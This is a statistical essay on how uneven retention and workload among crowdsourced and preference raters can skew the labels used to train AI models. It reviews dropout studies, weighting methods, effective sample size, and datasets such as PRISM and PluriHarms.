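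A visible standard can therefore change who is in a pool even if nobody works differently and the company dismisses no one. In this experiment, the people who left were, on average, less careful than those who stayed. On a preference task, the checks might be comparisons that the developer's staff had already judged, and raters whose tastes differ from the staff's might then leave as the careless labellers did. The experiment did not test this, but the possibility makes showing raters an agreement score seem risky. Soprano (2023), in *In Crowd Veritas*, a thesis on crowdsourced judgments of misinformation, also warns researchers that crowdworkers fear performance measurement.

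The paper's counts don't make clear how much work was lost under the strict, visible pass mark. The total of completed tasks in that group implies about ten per worker, similar to the other groups, but what appears to be the group's count of attention checks implies about six. If ten is right, the workers who stayed did enough extra tasks to make up for those who left, which raised their participation weights.

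Hata and colleagues also asked the 815 people who had done at least 100 tasks in the original image work to describe themselves, and 305 replied. Of these, 73 per cent were women and 27 per cent were 50 or older, an older and more female group than the workforce as a whole. The age difference fits what Difallah and colleagues found about activity, but the gender difference does not. Women may have been more willing to answer the questionnaire. But if 55 per cent of the long-term workers were women, the share among American workers in Difallah's survey, women would have had to reply at more than twice the rate of men to produce this result, which is possible but a large gap. Women may also have been no more active across the whole platform but more drawn to this particular job.

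### Who fails to come back

Researchers who follow the same people over time often know something about those who don't return, and losses are typically large. *Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research* (Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik, 2023) cites studies on Mechanical Turk that lost about 30 per cent of participants over several weeks or months and 55 per cent over periods of up to a year. On Prolific, one study lost a quarter of its inexperienced participants in two weeks, and another lost a quarter in a year and about 40 per cent in 19 months. These figures count people who did not return to a particular study, and many of them may have kept working for somebody else.

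Qureshi, Hays and Herman (2024), in *Dropout in a Longitudinal Survey of Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers*, give the most detailed account of who leaves. In 2021 they surveyed 1,678 workers with back pain and invited them to answer again after three and six months, for five dollars each time. All of them had completed at least 500 tasks with a 95 per cent approval rate and had passed a check that screened out people who claimed to have made-up illnesses. Even so, only 983 (59 per cent) answered the second survey, and 703 (42 per cent) answered all three.

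| Group in the first survey | Share who answered again after three months |
|---|---|
| Aged 25 to 34 | 51% |
| Aged 55 to 65 | 68% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 36% |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 62% |
| Highest qualification: high school | 75% |
| Highest qualification: bachelor's degree | 48% |
| Married or living with a partner | 52% |
| Never married | 71% |
| Men | 56% |
| Women | 61% |

Most of these differences remained after the researchers controlled for the other traits, though the small one between men and women did not. Slow workers were also more likely to drop out. Those who dropped out had taken 35 minutes over the first survey, against 30 for those who returned, and each extra minute lowered the odds of returning by about 2 per cent. Slow workers earn less per hour from a fixed fee, which could explain why they leave, but they may also have less time, poorer English or worse pain.

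The people who left had more pain to begin with. They averaged 10.4 on one standard disability questionnaire, compared with 8.1 for those who came back. This meets the condition for bias that Eckman and colleagues take from survey theory, which is that the tendency to take part is related to what the survey measures. Anyone who compared average pain among respondents in January and in April would have seen an improvement even if no one's back had got better.

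Nearly all the sorting happened early. Of the people who came back once, 72 per cent came back again, and the differences between groups mostly faded after that first return. If the same holds for a pool of raters, most of the selection happens in the first few weeks, and records that begin with established raters miss most of it. But this is only one study, conducted during the pandemic among people with a particular complaint.

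### How well weighting repaired the sample

Qureshi and colleagues tried to correct for dropout with inverse probability weighting. They used traits recorded in the first survey to estimate each person's probability of returning, then weighted each returner by one divided by that probability. A returner whose traits made returning unlikely therefore also represented several similar people who had left.

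The simplest version of the calculation uses one trait, such as whether a worker is Hispanic. Of 225 Hispanic workers, 82 returned, so each returning worker would count as 225/82, or 2.74, people. Of 1,453 other workers, 901 returned, so each of those would count as 1.61 people. Hispanic workers made up 13.4 per cent of the first survey and 8.3 per cent of the second, and the weights would restore their share to 13.4 per cent. The researchers used many traits at once, including age, marital status, type of pain and other illnesses.

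With these weights, the later samples closely resembled the original one in demographics and illnesses, apart from income, which was about $5,000 a year too high. Weighting also narrowed the gap in pain scores, but people who answered all three surveys still scored lower than the original group. Qureshi and colleagues think the remaining gap most likely reflects changes in people's pain over the six months. People may also have left for pain-related reasons not captured in the first survey, and weights based on that survey's answers could not correct for this.

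The same doubt would apply to a weighted pool of raters. A vendor can restore the original balance of ages and countries if it knows them, but it can restore the balance of tastes only if taste correlates with something it recorded, or if it collected some judgments from the raters who left before they did so. The study also had the advantage of a full questionnaire from everyone at the start, which vendors may lack.

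### Whether pay or instructions keep people

Ritchey and colleagues tested two ways to reduce dropout among 225 people on Prolific. Participants played two short learning games and then received a link to a questionnaire. The researchers advertised either $7.25 or $14.50 an hour and paid participants only after they finished both the games and the questionnaire. Some participants also had to read that the games could be boring and that quitting would harm the research, then type a promise to complete the entire task.

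At the lower pay rate, 44 per cent of people dropped out with the short instructions and 36 per cent with the longer ones. At the higher rate, about 23 per cent dropped out with either. Among people who saw the short instructions, doubling the pay multiplied the odds of finishing by 2.5 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 5.8). The longer instructions had no statistically detectable effect, but they may have reduced dropout slightly at the lower rate, where groups of about 60 people were too small to show whether the eight-point difference was due to chance. An earlier experiment on Mechanical Turk found that similar instructions cut dropout from about 50 to 20 per cent, but in a five-minute survey.

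Higher pay kept more people, but it isn't known which kinds of people it kept. The researchers asked about age, sex and income only in the second part, so the 73 people who dropped out never answered those questions. Doubling the pay could have kept a broader mix of participants or more of the same kind. Withholding all payment until the end may also have driven away people who couldn't afford to wait or didn't trust a stranger to pay. Soprano recommends partial payments and bonuses for studies with several sessions.

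### When leavers look like stayers

Two other studies compared the people who left with those who stayed and found no difference. In *A Culturally-Aware Tool for Crowdworkers*, Toxtli, Curtis and Savage (2024) recruited 126 workers on Toloka, an international crowdsourcing platform, to test a tool that notified them of new tasks. Participants had to install a browser plugin that logged their clicks, scrolling and earnings. Only 55 stayed for the full two weeks. The rest left in the first week, usually on the first day, before the tool had sent anyone a notification.

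The researchers found no significant association between leaving and gender, region of origin, or whether a worker preferred to do one thing at a time or several at once. They conclude that these results help to dispel concern about demographic survivorship bias. But the tests covered only 77 of the 126 people, so most of the 71 who left must be missing from the comparison of leavers with stayers. The test of region also has 34 degrees of freedom, whereas comparing the global north with the global south would give one. The researchers seem to have compared about 35 separate countries, with about two people in each, which would make the test very unlikely to detect a difference.

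Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) had much better retention in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, and they compared people's behaviour instead of their demographics. On 20 consecutive weekdays, participants recruited on Mechanical Turk played a game in which two players could each cooperate or exploit the other. Of the 113 who started, 94 finished. This is the most relevant of the null results because willingness to cooperate is closer to a value than age or gender is.

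The researchers compared each of the 19 dropouts with the finishers over the days both had played. Only one dropout fell in the most extreme 5 per cent of the distribution, the number expected by chance. In a second analysis, dropouts neither started at a significantly different level of cooperation nor changed differently over time. Almost all said they had forgotten sessions or that something outside their control had come up, and none blamed the way the others played.

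Both studies deserve as much attention as the back-pain survey, but neither could have found a moderate difference. Take a trait that about half of people have, such as being female. If *s* people stay and *l* leave, a study that uses the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap between the two groups of

1.4 × √(1/*s* + 1/*l*).

The smallest gap between stayers and leavers that the back-pain survey could reliably detect was 7 percentage points, with 983 people who returned and 695 who did not. For the cooperation game it was 35 points, as it was for the Toloka study if its 77 people were the 55 who stayed and the 22 who left. In the back-pain survey, 58 per cent of leavers and 37 per cent of returners had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, the largest gap in a common trait. A study as small as the other two would miss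 a gap of that size more often than it found it.

Toxtli and colleagues may have found a real difference but been unable to confirm it. People who preferred to do one thing at a time made up 56 per cent of the dropouts and 42 per cent of those who stayed. In a sample this small, a true gap of 14 points would reach statistical significance only about one time in five.

Mao and colleagues knew individual players well, having recorded thousands of choices by each finisher, but they had only 19 dropouts. Their count of extreme cases is especially unlikely to detect a difference. If all the dropouts had been half a standard deviation less cooperative than the finishers, about 1.5 of the 19 would have been in the most extreme 5 per cent, compared with 0.95 if there were no difference.

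The dropouts from the game may well have been ordinary players who forgot to log in. The researchers tried to keep everyone by choosing convenient hours, sending a reminder every evening and paying a $20 bonus for completing at least 18 sessions, so few people had a strong reason to leave. But they had also recruited a panel of several hundred workers beforehand, asked them to agree only if they would stay for the whole month, and admitted those who turned up on the first day. This process screened out people who disliked the commitment, or whose week was too unpredictable to promise it, before the count of 113 began.

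## When does uneven retention change the average judgment?

People who dropped out of the back-pain survey were in more pain than those who came back, so its average shifted, but the players who left the cooperation game seem to have been much like those who stayed. A short formula gives the exact shift that departures cause in an average, and it also applies when raters stay but do unequal amounts of work.

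### The covariance formula

Suppose that a pool has *N* raters. Rater *i* supplies *a*ᵢ labels and, on a certain kind of comparison, picks the more cautious of two answers with probability *y*ᵢ. Counting every rater once gives the plain average, *ȳ*. A dataset counts every label once, so busy raters count for more, and the average to expect in the data is

Σ *a*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ *a*ᵢ.

Dividing top and bottom by *N* turns this into the mean of the products *a*ᵢ*y*ᵢ, divided by *ā*, the mean number of labels per rater. The covariance of *a* and *y* is the mean of their products minus the product of their means, so the mean of the products equals *āȳ* + Cov(*a*, *y*). Dividing that by *ā* gives

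data average = *ȳ* + Cov(*a*, *y*) / *ā*.

The last term is the skew. In an invented example with four raters, three supply 10 labels each and pick the cautious answer 40 per cent of the time, and the fourth supplies 70 labels and picks it 80 per cent of the time. The plain average of the four rates is 50 per cent. The mean product of label count and rate is 17, and *āȳ* is 25 × 0.5 = 12.5, so the covariance is 4.5 and the skew is 4.5/25, or 18 percentage points. Adding the skew to the plain average gives 68 per cent, the share of all labels that favour the cautious answer.

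The covariance can also be split into parts:

skew = *R* × (*S*ₐ / *ā*) × *S*ᵧ.

Here *R* is the correlation between workload and judgment. *S*ₐ / *ā*, the standard deviation of the workloads divided by their mean, measures how unevenly the raters share the work, and *S*ᵧ measures how much they disagree. If any of the three is zero, so is the skew. A pool could lose nine in ten raters without changing the expected average if those who left had the same mix of tastes as those who stayed.

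Survey statisticians have used nearly the same formula for decades. *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, by Flygare and Hedlin, traces it to work that Jelke Bethlehem published in 1988. Bethlehem's *Working with Response Probabilities* (2020) gives the bias of a survey average as approximately *R* × *S*ᵨ × *S*ᵧ / *ρ̄*, where *ρ* is a person's probability of responding, and derives the same expression for web surveys that anyone may fill in. His version is approximate because it averages over who might respond, whereas the formula for raters uses the actual label counts. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, by Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), gives an exact version for any weighted average, which reduces to the formula for raters when each person's weight is *a*ᵢ / *ā*.

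When people either answer once or not at all, the skew in the average is the share who left multiplied by the stayers' average minus the leavers' average. In the back-pain survey, which lost 41 per cent of its respondents, the skew was 0.41 × (8.1 − 10.4), or about −0.94 points on a disability score that averaged about 9 in the full group.

Retention can be uneven in labelling because raters can differ in how much they do as well as in whether they take part. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, give an example of how raters' judgments could become correlated with their willingness to do the work. A keen cyclist who is annoyed by cars parked in bike lanes may be more willing to label photographs of possible violations, and also more likely than others to see a violation in them. They expect such correlations in many labelling tasks but did not measure them.

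The plain average can include people outside the pool. If the reference population is everyone who uses a chatbot, nearly all of them have *a*ᵢ = 0, and the formula still holds. But the error can be larger when participation is low. Bethlehem calculates that a survey with a 60 per cent response rate can be wrong by at most 0.8 standard deviations of the answer. For a Dutch web survey completed by 170,000 of 12.8 million adults, his upper limit is 8.6 standard deviations. The error reaches these limits only if everyone who took part gave one answer and everyone else would have given another, but the limits show that a large number of participants does not guarantee a small error.

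A pool's skew varies with the kind of question because *y* depends on what the raters are comparing. If one answer contains an arithmetic error that everybody notices, all the raters agree and the skew is zero, no matter who has left. On questions with a right answer, a correlation can even improve the data if the busiest workers are also the most accurate. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) reports simulations in which the correlation between workers' participation and their accuracy, varied from −1 to 1, had a large effect on how often the combined labels were correct. On matters of taste, the busiest raters' preferences count for more without making the data more accurate.

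### An invented pool with two kinds of rater

An invented example shows how a skew develops over time. Raters in group A pick the cautious answer 60 per cent of the time, and raters in group B pick it 30 per cent of the time. Equal numbers join from each group, so the average at entry is 45 per cent. Group A has a half-life of 18 months and group B has one of 6 months. Nobody changes their mind, and everyone still in the pool does the same amount of work each month.

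Suppose first that the vendor hires everyone on one day and never hires again. After *t* months, 2^(−*t*/18) of group A and 2^(−*t*/6) of group B remain. At 12 months these shares are 63 and 25 per cent, so group A makes up 63/88, or about 72 per cent, of the people left. The average has risen to 0.72 × 60 + 0.28 × 30, or about 51.5 per cent. By 24 months it is about 56 per cent, and it approaches 60 as group B disappears.

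If a vendor instead hires the same number from each group every month, newcomers keep replacing the members of B who leave, and each group's share of the pool eventually becomes proportional to how long its members stay. Members of A stay three times as long as members of B, so A makes up three-quarters of the pool, and the average settles at 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 30, or 52.5 per cent.

| Months since the start | One cohort, no later hiring | Steady, equal hiring |
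|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 6 | 48.4% | 46.6% |
| 12 | 51.5% | 47.9% |
| 24 | 55.9% | 49.8% |
| 36 | 58.2% | 50.9% |
| Long run | 60.0% | 52.5% |

The right-hand column also gives the average of all labels the single cohort has produced up to each date. A developer who trains on all the labels collected so far gets a smaller skew than one who uses only the latest month's, because many of the early labels came from group B.

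Unequal work adds to the effect of unequal retention. If each member of A also does three times as much work per month as each member of B, then A supplies nine labels for every one from B in the mature pool, and the average is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 30, or 57 per cent. The covariance formula gives the same answer. Over a whole career, a member of A supplies on average nine units of work and a member of B one, so the mean, *ā*, is 5. The covariance is 0.6, so the skew is 0.6/5, or 12 points above the 45 per cent at entry.

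### Constant skew and drift

In the mature pool, the monthly average stays at 52.5 per cent as long as the vendor keeps hiring and losing people at the same rates. This is 7.5 points more cautious than the average among the people who joined, and a model trained on any month's data learns from that skewed mix. A developer who compares each month with the last will see no change and may conclude that selection is not a problem.

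The average drifts while a pool is ageing, or when entry or exit changes. If the mature pool stops hiring, its average rises from 52.5 to 54.8 per cent in six months and to 56.5 in a year. If the vendor triples the workforce in a few days, as roughly happened on the project that Bianet described, two-thirds of the pool are newcomers who average 45 per cent, and the overall figure falls to 47.5. It then rises again as the new members of B leave. A developer unaware of the hiring might think that raters had suddenly become bolder and then gradually more cautious.

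The mix of nationalities on Mechanical Turk changed in a similar way, although nobody measured whether judgments changed with it. Difallah and colleagues found that the share of workers from the United States dropped sharply around May 2016, while the shares from Canada, Britain and some other countries rose. They believe Amazon had reversed a 2012 policy that restricted sign-ups from abroad. The international share then fell steadily towards its earlier level. This could have happened because the newcomers left sooner or because they just answered the survey less often, and the data do not show which.

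Data with a constant skew can still be useful for tracking change. *Big data, big problems* (2021) makes this argument for CTIS, a very large American COVID-19 survey that consistently overestimated vaccination rates. Its designers wanted it to detect trends, such as a sudden rise in symptoms in one area, and a survey that is wrong by a similar amount every week can do that. Similarly, ratings with a constant skew can show a developer whether raters like the new model more than the old one, but not how cautious the model should be, because that depends on the level of the ratings rather than the change in them.

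According to the paper, a survey's measured error can also grow without any change in how the survey selects people. If new comparisons divide the groups in the invented pool more sharply, so that A picks the cautious answer 70 per cent of the time and B still picks it 30 per cent of the time, the mature pool shows 60 per cent against a plain average of 50. The skew grows from 7.5 to 10 points, even though the same people are doing the same work.

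### The effective number of raters

Uneven work has a cost even when it has no systematic connection with judgment. Suppose the raters are a random draw from some larger group, and their individual probabilities *y*ᵢ vary with standard deviation σ. If rater *i* supplies a share *s*ᵢ of the labels, the variance of the data average due to which raters happened to be drawn is σ² Σ *s*ᵢ². With *n* equally busy raters it would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

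*n*_eff = (Σ *a*ᵢ)² / Σ *a*ᵢ².

Ten raters with equal workloads have an effective number of ten. If one of them does almost everything, it is close to one.

In Anthropic's early data, roughly 20 people supplied about 80 per cent of the labels. The sum of their squared shares is smallest if they contributed equally, at 4 per cent each, which gives 20 × 0.04² = 0.032. Everybody else can only add to this sum, so the formula gives an effective number of at most 1/0.032, or about 31, even if thousands of other people supplied the remaining fifth.

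If half the raters choose the cautious answer 60 per cent of the time and the other half choose it 30 per cent of the time, σ is 15 points. In that case, 31 effective raters give a standard error of 2.7 points, while 200 equally busy raters would give 1.1. More labels from the same people would measure their tastes more precisely but would not reduce this error, because the error depends on which people are in the data. The average also moves by 1.2 points if a person who supplies 4 per cent of the labels leaves and someone from the other group takes over the work.

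The effective number is also related to the skew, since *N* / *n*_eff equals 1 + (*S*ₐ / *ā*)². Unequal activity distorted the simple count of Mechanical Turk's workforce by the same factor. The factor is about 4.2 for the distribution of activity that Difallah and colleagues fitted to their survey, so the effective number for a pool with workloads that uneven would be about a quarter of its headcount. It may well be lower for labelling work, because nobody could answer their survey more than once in 30 days, while a keen rater can work all day.

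A weak correlation between workload and judgment skews the average more when a few raters do most of the work. In a hypothetical pool of 200 raters, 20 split 80 per cent of the work equally and the other 180 split the rest equally, so *S*ₐ / *ā* is about 2.3. If the correlation is 0.1 and σ is again 15 points, the skew is 0.1 × 2.3 × 15, or about 3.5 points.

The skew can be large even when the effective number is high. Kawano and colleagues distinguish this usual measure, which goes back to the statistician Leslie Kish, from one by Xiao-Li Meng that includes selection bias. Meng's measure gives the size of a perfectly random sample that would have the same typical error. In Kawano and colleagues' illustration, 3 million people out of 300 million take part, and the correlation between taking part and the answer is 0.005. Those 3 million responses have the same typical error as about 400 from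 a random sample.

Election polling provides a real case. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) compares a large 2024 poll with the results in each American state. In small states such as Vermont and Wyoming, the error in Donald Trump's share fell within the usual margin. In the states with the largest samples, including California and Texas, it exceeded ten standard deviations, though the estimates there were not necessarily further from the truth in percentage points. A larger sample shrinks the margin of error that a pollster calculates but not the skew, so the pollster becomes more confident in a wrong number. Similarly, a developer who buys ten times as many labels from the same skewed pool gets a smaller margin of error around an average that is just as skewed.

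### What can be recovered after people leave

Whether anyone can undo a skew depends on why people left. Statisticians distinguish three cases, with names that are easy to confuse.

If leaving is unrelated to judgment and to everything else in the data, the missing labels are "missing completely at random". In the invented pool, this would happen if a coin toss decided which raters got the short half-life. The average among those who remain would still be 45 per cent, apart from chance variation, so the developer would lose only precision and need no correction.

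Leaving may instead depend on traits that the vendor has recorded, and on nothing else related to judgment. The standard term is "missing at random", although the departures are not random in the everyday sense. Suppose the raters in group A have legal training, those in group B do not, and the vendor knows which raters are in each group. Each group starts with 1,000 people, and after a year 630 remain in A and 250 in B. Inverse probability weighting, as in the back-pain survey, gives each remaining member of A a weight of 1,000/630 and each remaining member of B a weight of 1,000/250, which brings the average back from 51.5 to 45 per cent. Using the remaining members of each group to predict what its leavers would have chosen gives the same answer here.

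Recovering the average this way reduces precision and eventually fails. With these weights, the 880 people who remain have an effective sample size of about 716. After five years, about 99 members of A and one member of B would remain. That one person would have to represent the original thousand members of B, and if nobody from B were left, weighting could not recover the group's judgments.

The hardest case is when raters' judgments affect whether they leave, even among raters with the same recorded traits. Statisticians call this "not missing at random". For example, raters who like blunt answers might leave because they get tired of seeing an agreement score that counts their judgments as wrong. Sverchkov, in *Testing Bias of Mean Estimates Due to Not Missing at Random Nonresponse*, writes that most methods of adjusting surveys assume missing at random, but that this assumption fails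 in many practical situations.

Weighting by a trait that is only related to taste removes little of the skew. Suppose that the two groups now differ in temperament, which the vendor does not record, and that 80 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B have legal training. Temperament still determines both how long people stay and how they judge. After a year, the remaining raters with legal training average 57.3 per cent and those without it 41.6. Weighting these two categories back to equal shares gives 49.4 per cent, against 51.5 before weighting and a true figure of 45. Legal training matches temperament for four people in five, but correcting for it removes less than a third of the skew. Each category has lost more of its B members than its A members, and weighting doesn't change the mix within a category. *How accurate are self-selection web surveys?* (2008), published by Statistics Netherlands,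 examined weighting and the use of a separate reference survey and concluded that neither was guaranteed to work.

Researchers cannot measure the leftover skew from the remaining labels alone, because calculating the covariance requires the judgments of the people who left. Without further assumptions, the remaining labels only limit the full cohort's average to a range. In the invented cohort, 44 per cent of raters remain after a year, and they choose the cautious answer 51.5 per cent of the time on average. The full cohort's average could be anywhere from 23 per cent, if the leavers would always have rejected the cautious answer, to 79 per cent, if they would always have chosen it.

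An analyst can narrow this range by making assumptions and varying them. *Formulating the Proxy Pattern-Mixture Model as a Selection Model* (2024) develops one such method. It uses regression to combine the recorded traits into a single proxy for the missing answer. The analyst then tries different assumptions about how strongly responding depends on the answer itself. If the estimate hardly changes, the skew probably doesn't matter for the decision at hand, but the method cannot establish which assumption is true.

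Judgments people gave before they left are more informative. If every rater in the invented cohort had labelled some of the same comparisons in the first week, and the vendor had kept the records under each rater's identifier, the developer could calculate the 45 per cent directly. The developer could also use those early judgments as a recorded trait when weighting later data. The weighting would work only as well as the early judgments predict what the leavers would think now, which the developer can't check once they have left.

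## Do the raters who remain judge differently?

No published study seems to have followed preference raters over time and compared the values of those who left with those of the raters who stayed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that the datasets available for analysis typically contain the prompt, the candidate answers and the choice between them. Outsiders would struggle to do such a study with these datasets because, without an identifier for each rater, they can't tell who stopped rating.

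The evidence is indirect. A little of it comes from people who left or returned to other kinds of labelling. The rest concerns how much judgments differ between people, and whether the traits that keep people in the work are associated with those differences.

### Leavers and returners in other labelling work

*Exploring Indicators of Developers' Sentiment Perceptions in Student Software Projects* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. In it, 81 students labelled sentiment in up to four rounds, and 48 stopped after one. The researchers compared several starting characteristics of these 48 with those of the 33 who continued. After correction for the number of tests, the only clear difference was that the students who stopped had given more negative labels in their first round. Among participants who started in the first of the four rounds, each extra negative label multiplied the odds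 of completing a second by 0.66 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.50 to 0.87). A student who gave three more negative labels than a classmate therefore had less than a third of the classmate's odds of continuing.

If the leavers would have kept labelling in the same way, their departure alone made the average label more positive. This pattern would worry a buyer of preference data, but it is one exploratory result from a small group. Students who were fed up with their project might both read messages more negatively and stop volunteering, and paid raters may leave for quite different reasons.

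*Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), a study of misinformation, compared returning raters with new ones. Each month from May to August 2020, 100 new Mechanical Turk workers judged how true a set of statements about COVID-19 were. The researchers also invited earlier workers back, and 29 of May's 100 returned in June. With a few small exceptions, returning workers were at least as accurate as the new workers who judged the same statements. They also took longer, spending an average of 213 seconds on each statement in August, compared with 140 for new workers.

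The researchers attribute the difference to experience, but careful people may also have been more willing to return. The study compared returners' later attempts with other people's first attempts, so it can't separate the two explanations. Comparing both groups' first attempts would separate them, since nobody had practised by then.

Newcomers recruited in August did worse than those recruited in May. On 24 statements that workers often misjudged, 27 of 186 answers in May cited an irrelevant web page and gave no explanation, compared with 166 of 220 in August. Each month's recruitment excluded everyone who had taken part before, so the study may have been running out of conscientious workers on the platform. The study offers little guidance on matters of taste, such as the choice between a firm answer and a tactful one.

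### How much judgments vary from person to person

PRISM is the most detailed public record of who prefers which answers. To build it, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024) used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants filled in a survey about themselves and their values, then held conversations with chatbots, some on any subject they liked and others on something controversial or important to them. Up to four of the study's 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". An earlier dataset, DICES, recorded the demographics of several raters for each conversation, but Kirk and colleagues believe PRISM was the first to link preference ratings to detailed survey answers.

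The participants largely agreed that a chatbot should be factual, fluent and helpful, and rated the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed far more about whether it should reflect their values, which they rated at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26 points. Losing particular raters should therefore matter more for questions of value than for questions of competence.

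The models' rankings also depended on who was rating. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when the researchers counted only participants in the United States. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of this movement may be chance, since the researchers found that samples of 100 people were too noisy to separate the top ten models reliably. People in different places also asked about different things, which could contribute. But disagreement persisted when people asked the same question. Seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked near-identical versions of "Does God exist?"

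Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a few people choose one model for everybody. They drew groups of 10 to 100 participants at random, took each group's favourite model, and checked how highly the wider sample had rated it. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the wider sample liked less. In the American sample, groups of 100 men chose worse for the population than representative groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white participants seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole but worse for people who were not white, which the overall average would not show.

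Groups can differ in this way even when demographics explain little of the disagreement between raters. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people on Prolific rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (extremely harmful). They recorded ten demographic traits and gave participants questionnaires on values, moral views, empathy and familiarity with AI. People with more experience of online toxicity, and heavier users of social media, gave higher harm ratings. Participants who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones. All these traits together explained only 2.3 per cent of the variance in ratings, or 6.9 per cent when the researchers let traits interact. Features of the prompts explained 27 per cent.

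A figure of 2.3 per cent is not negligible, because most of the variance in such a study comes from the prompts, which range from harmless questions to requests for help with crimes. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 35 points, the part that traits predict has a standard deviation of √0.023 × 35, or about 5.3 points. If a pool then lost the half of its raters whose traits predicted the highest harm ratings, its average would fall by about 4 points. Real attrition is rarely that lopsided, so demographic imbalance alone would probably move the average by a point or two.

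Differences that traits don't capture could matter more. Li and colleagues found that safety models predicted ratings significantly better when fitted to the individual rater. Two people with the same age, schooling and politics can still have very different ideas of harm. The findings about particular traits also call for caution, because the analysis appears to treat all 15,000 ratings as separate evidence although they come from only 100 people. That would make chance differences between those people look more certain than they are.

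Raters can even interpret the question differently. Anthropic deliberately left "harmful" undefined for the crowdworkers who provoked its early assistant. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audited the resulting dataset and found that some workers considered conversations about farts or alphabet soup harmful, while others asked about bestiality and violent crime. Because so few people supplied most of the early data, losing one or two of them could have changed both the labels and the range of harms the dataset covered.

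### Traits that might tie staying to judging

Need for money may affect both whether raters stay and how they judge. It brought Katya back to Mercor after she had closed the page, and it could also make a rater reluctant to mark down an answer that the client seems to like. Researchers have tested whether income predicts either one, though in different groups of people, and found little. Household income did not predict how often Mechanical Turk workers answered Difallah and colleagues' survey, and it was not among the traits that predicted harm ratings in PluriHarms. Earlier research that Soprano reviews found that pay influenced whether people abandoned a task, but not whether they returned for a second wave. However, income is a poor measure of need. An engineer who has just lost a well-paid job may need the work more than a student who lives with their parents. Nobody seems to have tested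 whether need itself predicts both retention and judgment.

Tolerance for distressing material could have a larger effect, at least on safety data. Anthropic's workers chose the less harmful of two replies, and Chehbouni and colleagues judged 43.7 per cent of the chosen replies to be harmful. The workers were often choosing between two unpleasant replies, and people who found this upsetting had a good reason to stop, though it is unknown whether they did.

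Experience of online toxicity was one of the strongest predictors of higher harm ratings in PluriHarms, so something close to this trait does seem to be related to how raters judge harm. The direction of any skew is still hard to guess. People who have seen a lot of abuse may be used to it and stay, which would make the remaining pool stricter than the original, or they may have had enough and leave, which would make it more permissive. To find out, a study would need to record both exposure and departure, and none appears to have done so with preference raters.

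The evidence on whether slow workers leave is contradictory. They were more likely to drop out of the back-pain survey, but the workers who returned to the COVID-19 study were slower than the newcomers. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) reports answers to questions about fairness given with and without a timer. When people gave their own opinion, about 57 per cent of answers were "unfair" with the timer and 56 per cent without. The largest gap for two of the answers was under four points, in what people thought an average American would say. The timer results show how people answer when they have to hurry, but people who are naturally quick may differ in other ways. No study has compared the tastes of fast and slow preference raters and recorded which of them stayed.

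Companies select most deliberately for readiness to follow instructions. *DynaSent* (2020), a dataset of text labelled as positive, negative or neutral, is a small-scale example of this process. After each batch, its creators calculated how often each Mechanical Turk worker agreed with the majority. They removed anyone who disagreed more than 80 per cent of the time and had other workers relabel the same examples. If an example ended up with more than five labels, they kept those from the workers who agreed with the majority most often.

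The cutoff for removal was lenient, but ranking workers by agreement also reduced the influence of people who stayed. The creators judged by their own intuitions that the labels had improved greatly. They acknowledged that they did not know why some workers disagreed. The possible reasons they listed included inattention, poor reading comprehension, and a "genuinely different perspective."

There is only indirect evidence on whether obedient raters have different tastes. The closest evidence is a composite trait in PluriHarms that contrasts respect for power and authority with concern for everyone's welfare. People nearer the authority end gave more weight to sexual content in their harm ratings and less weight to harm to children and to fairness. The effects were small, and someone can value authority without being good at following a rating guide. Hata and colleagues showed that a strict,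 visible pass mark changes who keeps working, but they tested it on image descriptions with right answers. Again, there is some evidence that selection changes who stays and some that raters' traits are related to their judgments, but nobody has measured both in the same raters.

### What an inconsistency filter removes

A developer can also change who remains by dropping raters who seem unreliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifted average ratings by over 13 points out of 100. Both figures come from the PluriHarms dataset alone, although the paper's summary presents them as findings from PluriHarms and a second dataset, PRISM. The details of the analysis also suggest a smaller effect than these figures imply.

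The researchers had three language models sort the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and kept the labels on which all three agreed. They then took every case in which a rater had judged at least five prompts on one theme and calculated

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in random sets of the same rater's scores.

A value well below 1 means that the rater gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme. The researchers split the raters at the median and found that the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The average for all raters lies about midway between the two, so dropping the less consistent half would raise it by roughly 6.6 points.

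To count flipped verdicts, they repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. The majority verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The reported 18.6 per cent appears to be the sum of these, 28 out of 150. If so, keeping only the consistent raters changed about 11 per cent of verdicts. Because the creators of PluriHarms designed nearly two-thirds of its prompts to be borderline, any split of the raters would probably change some verdicts, and a random split would show how many.

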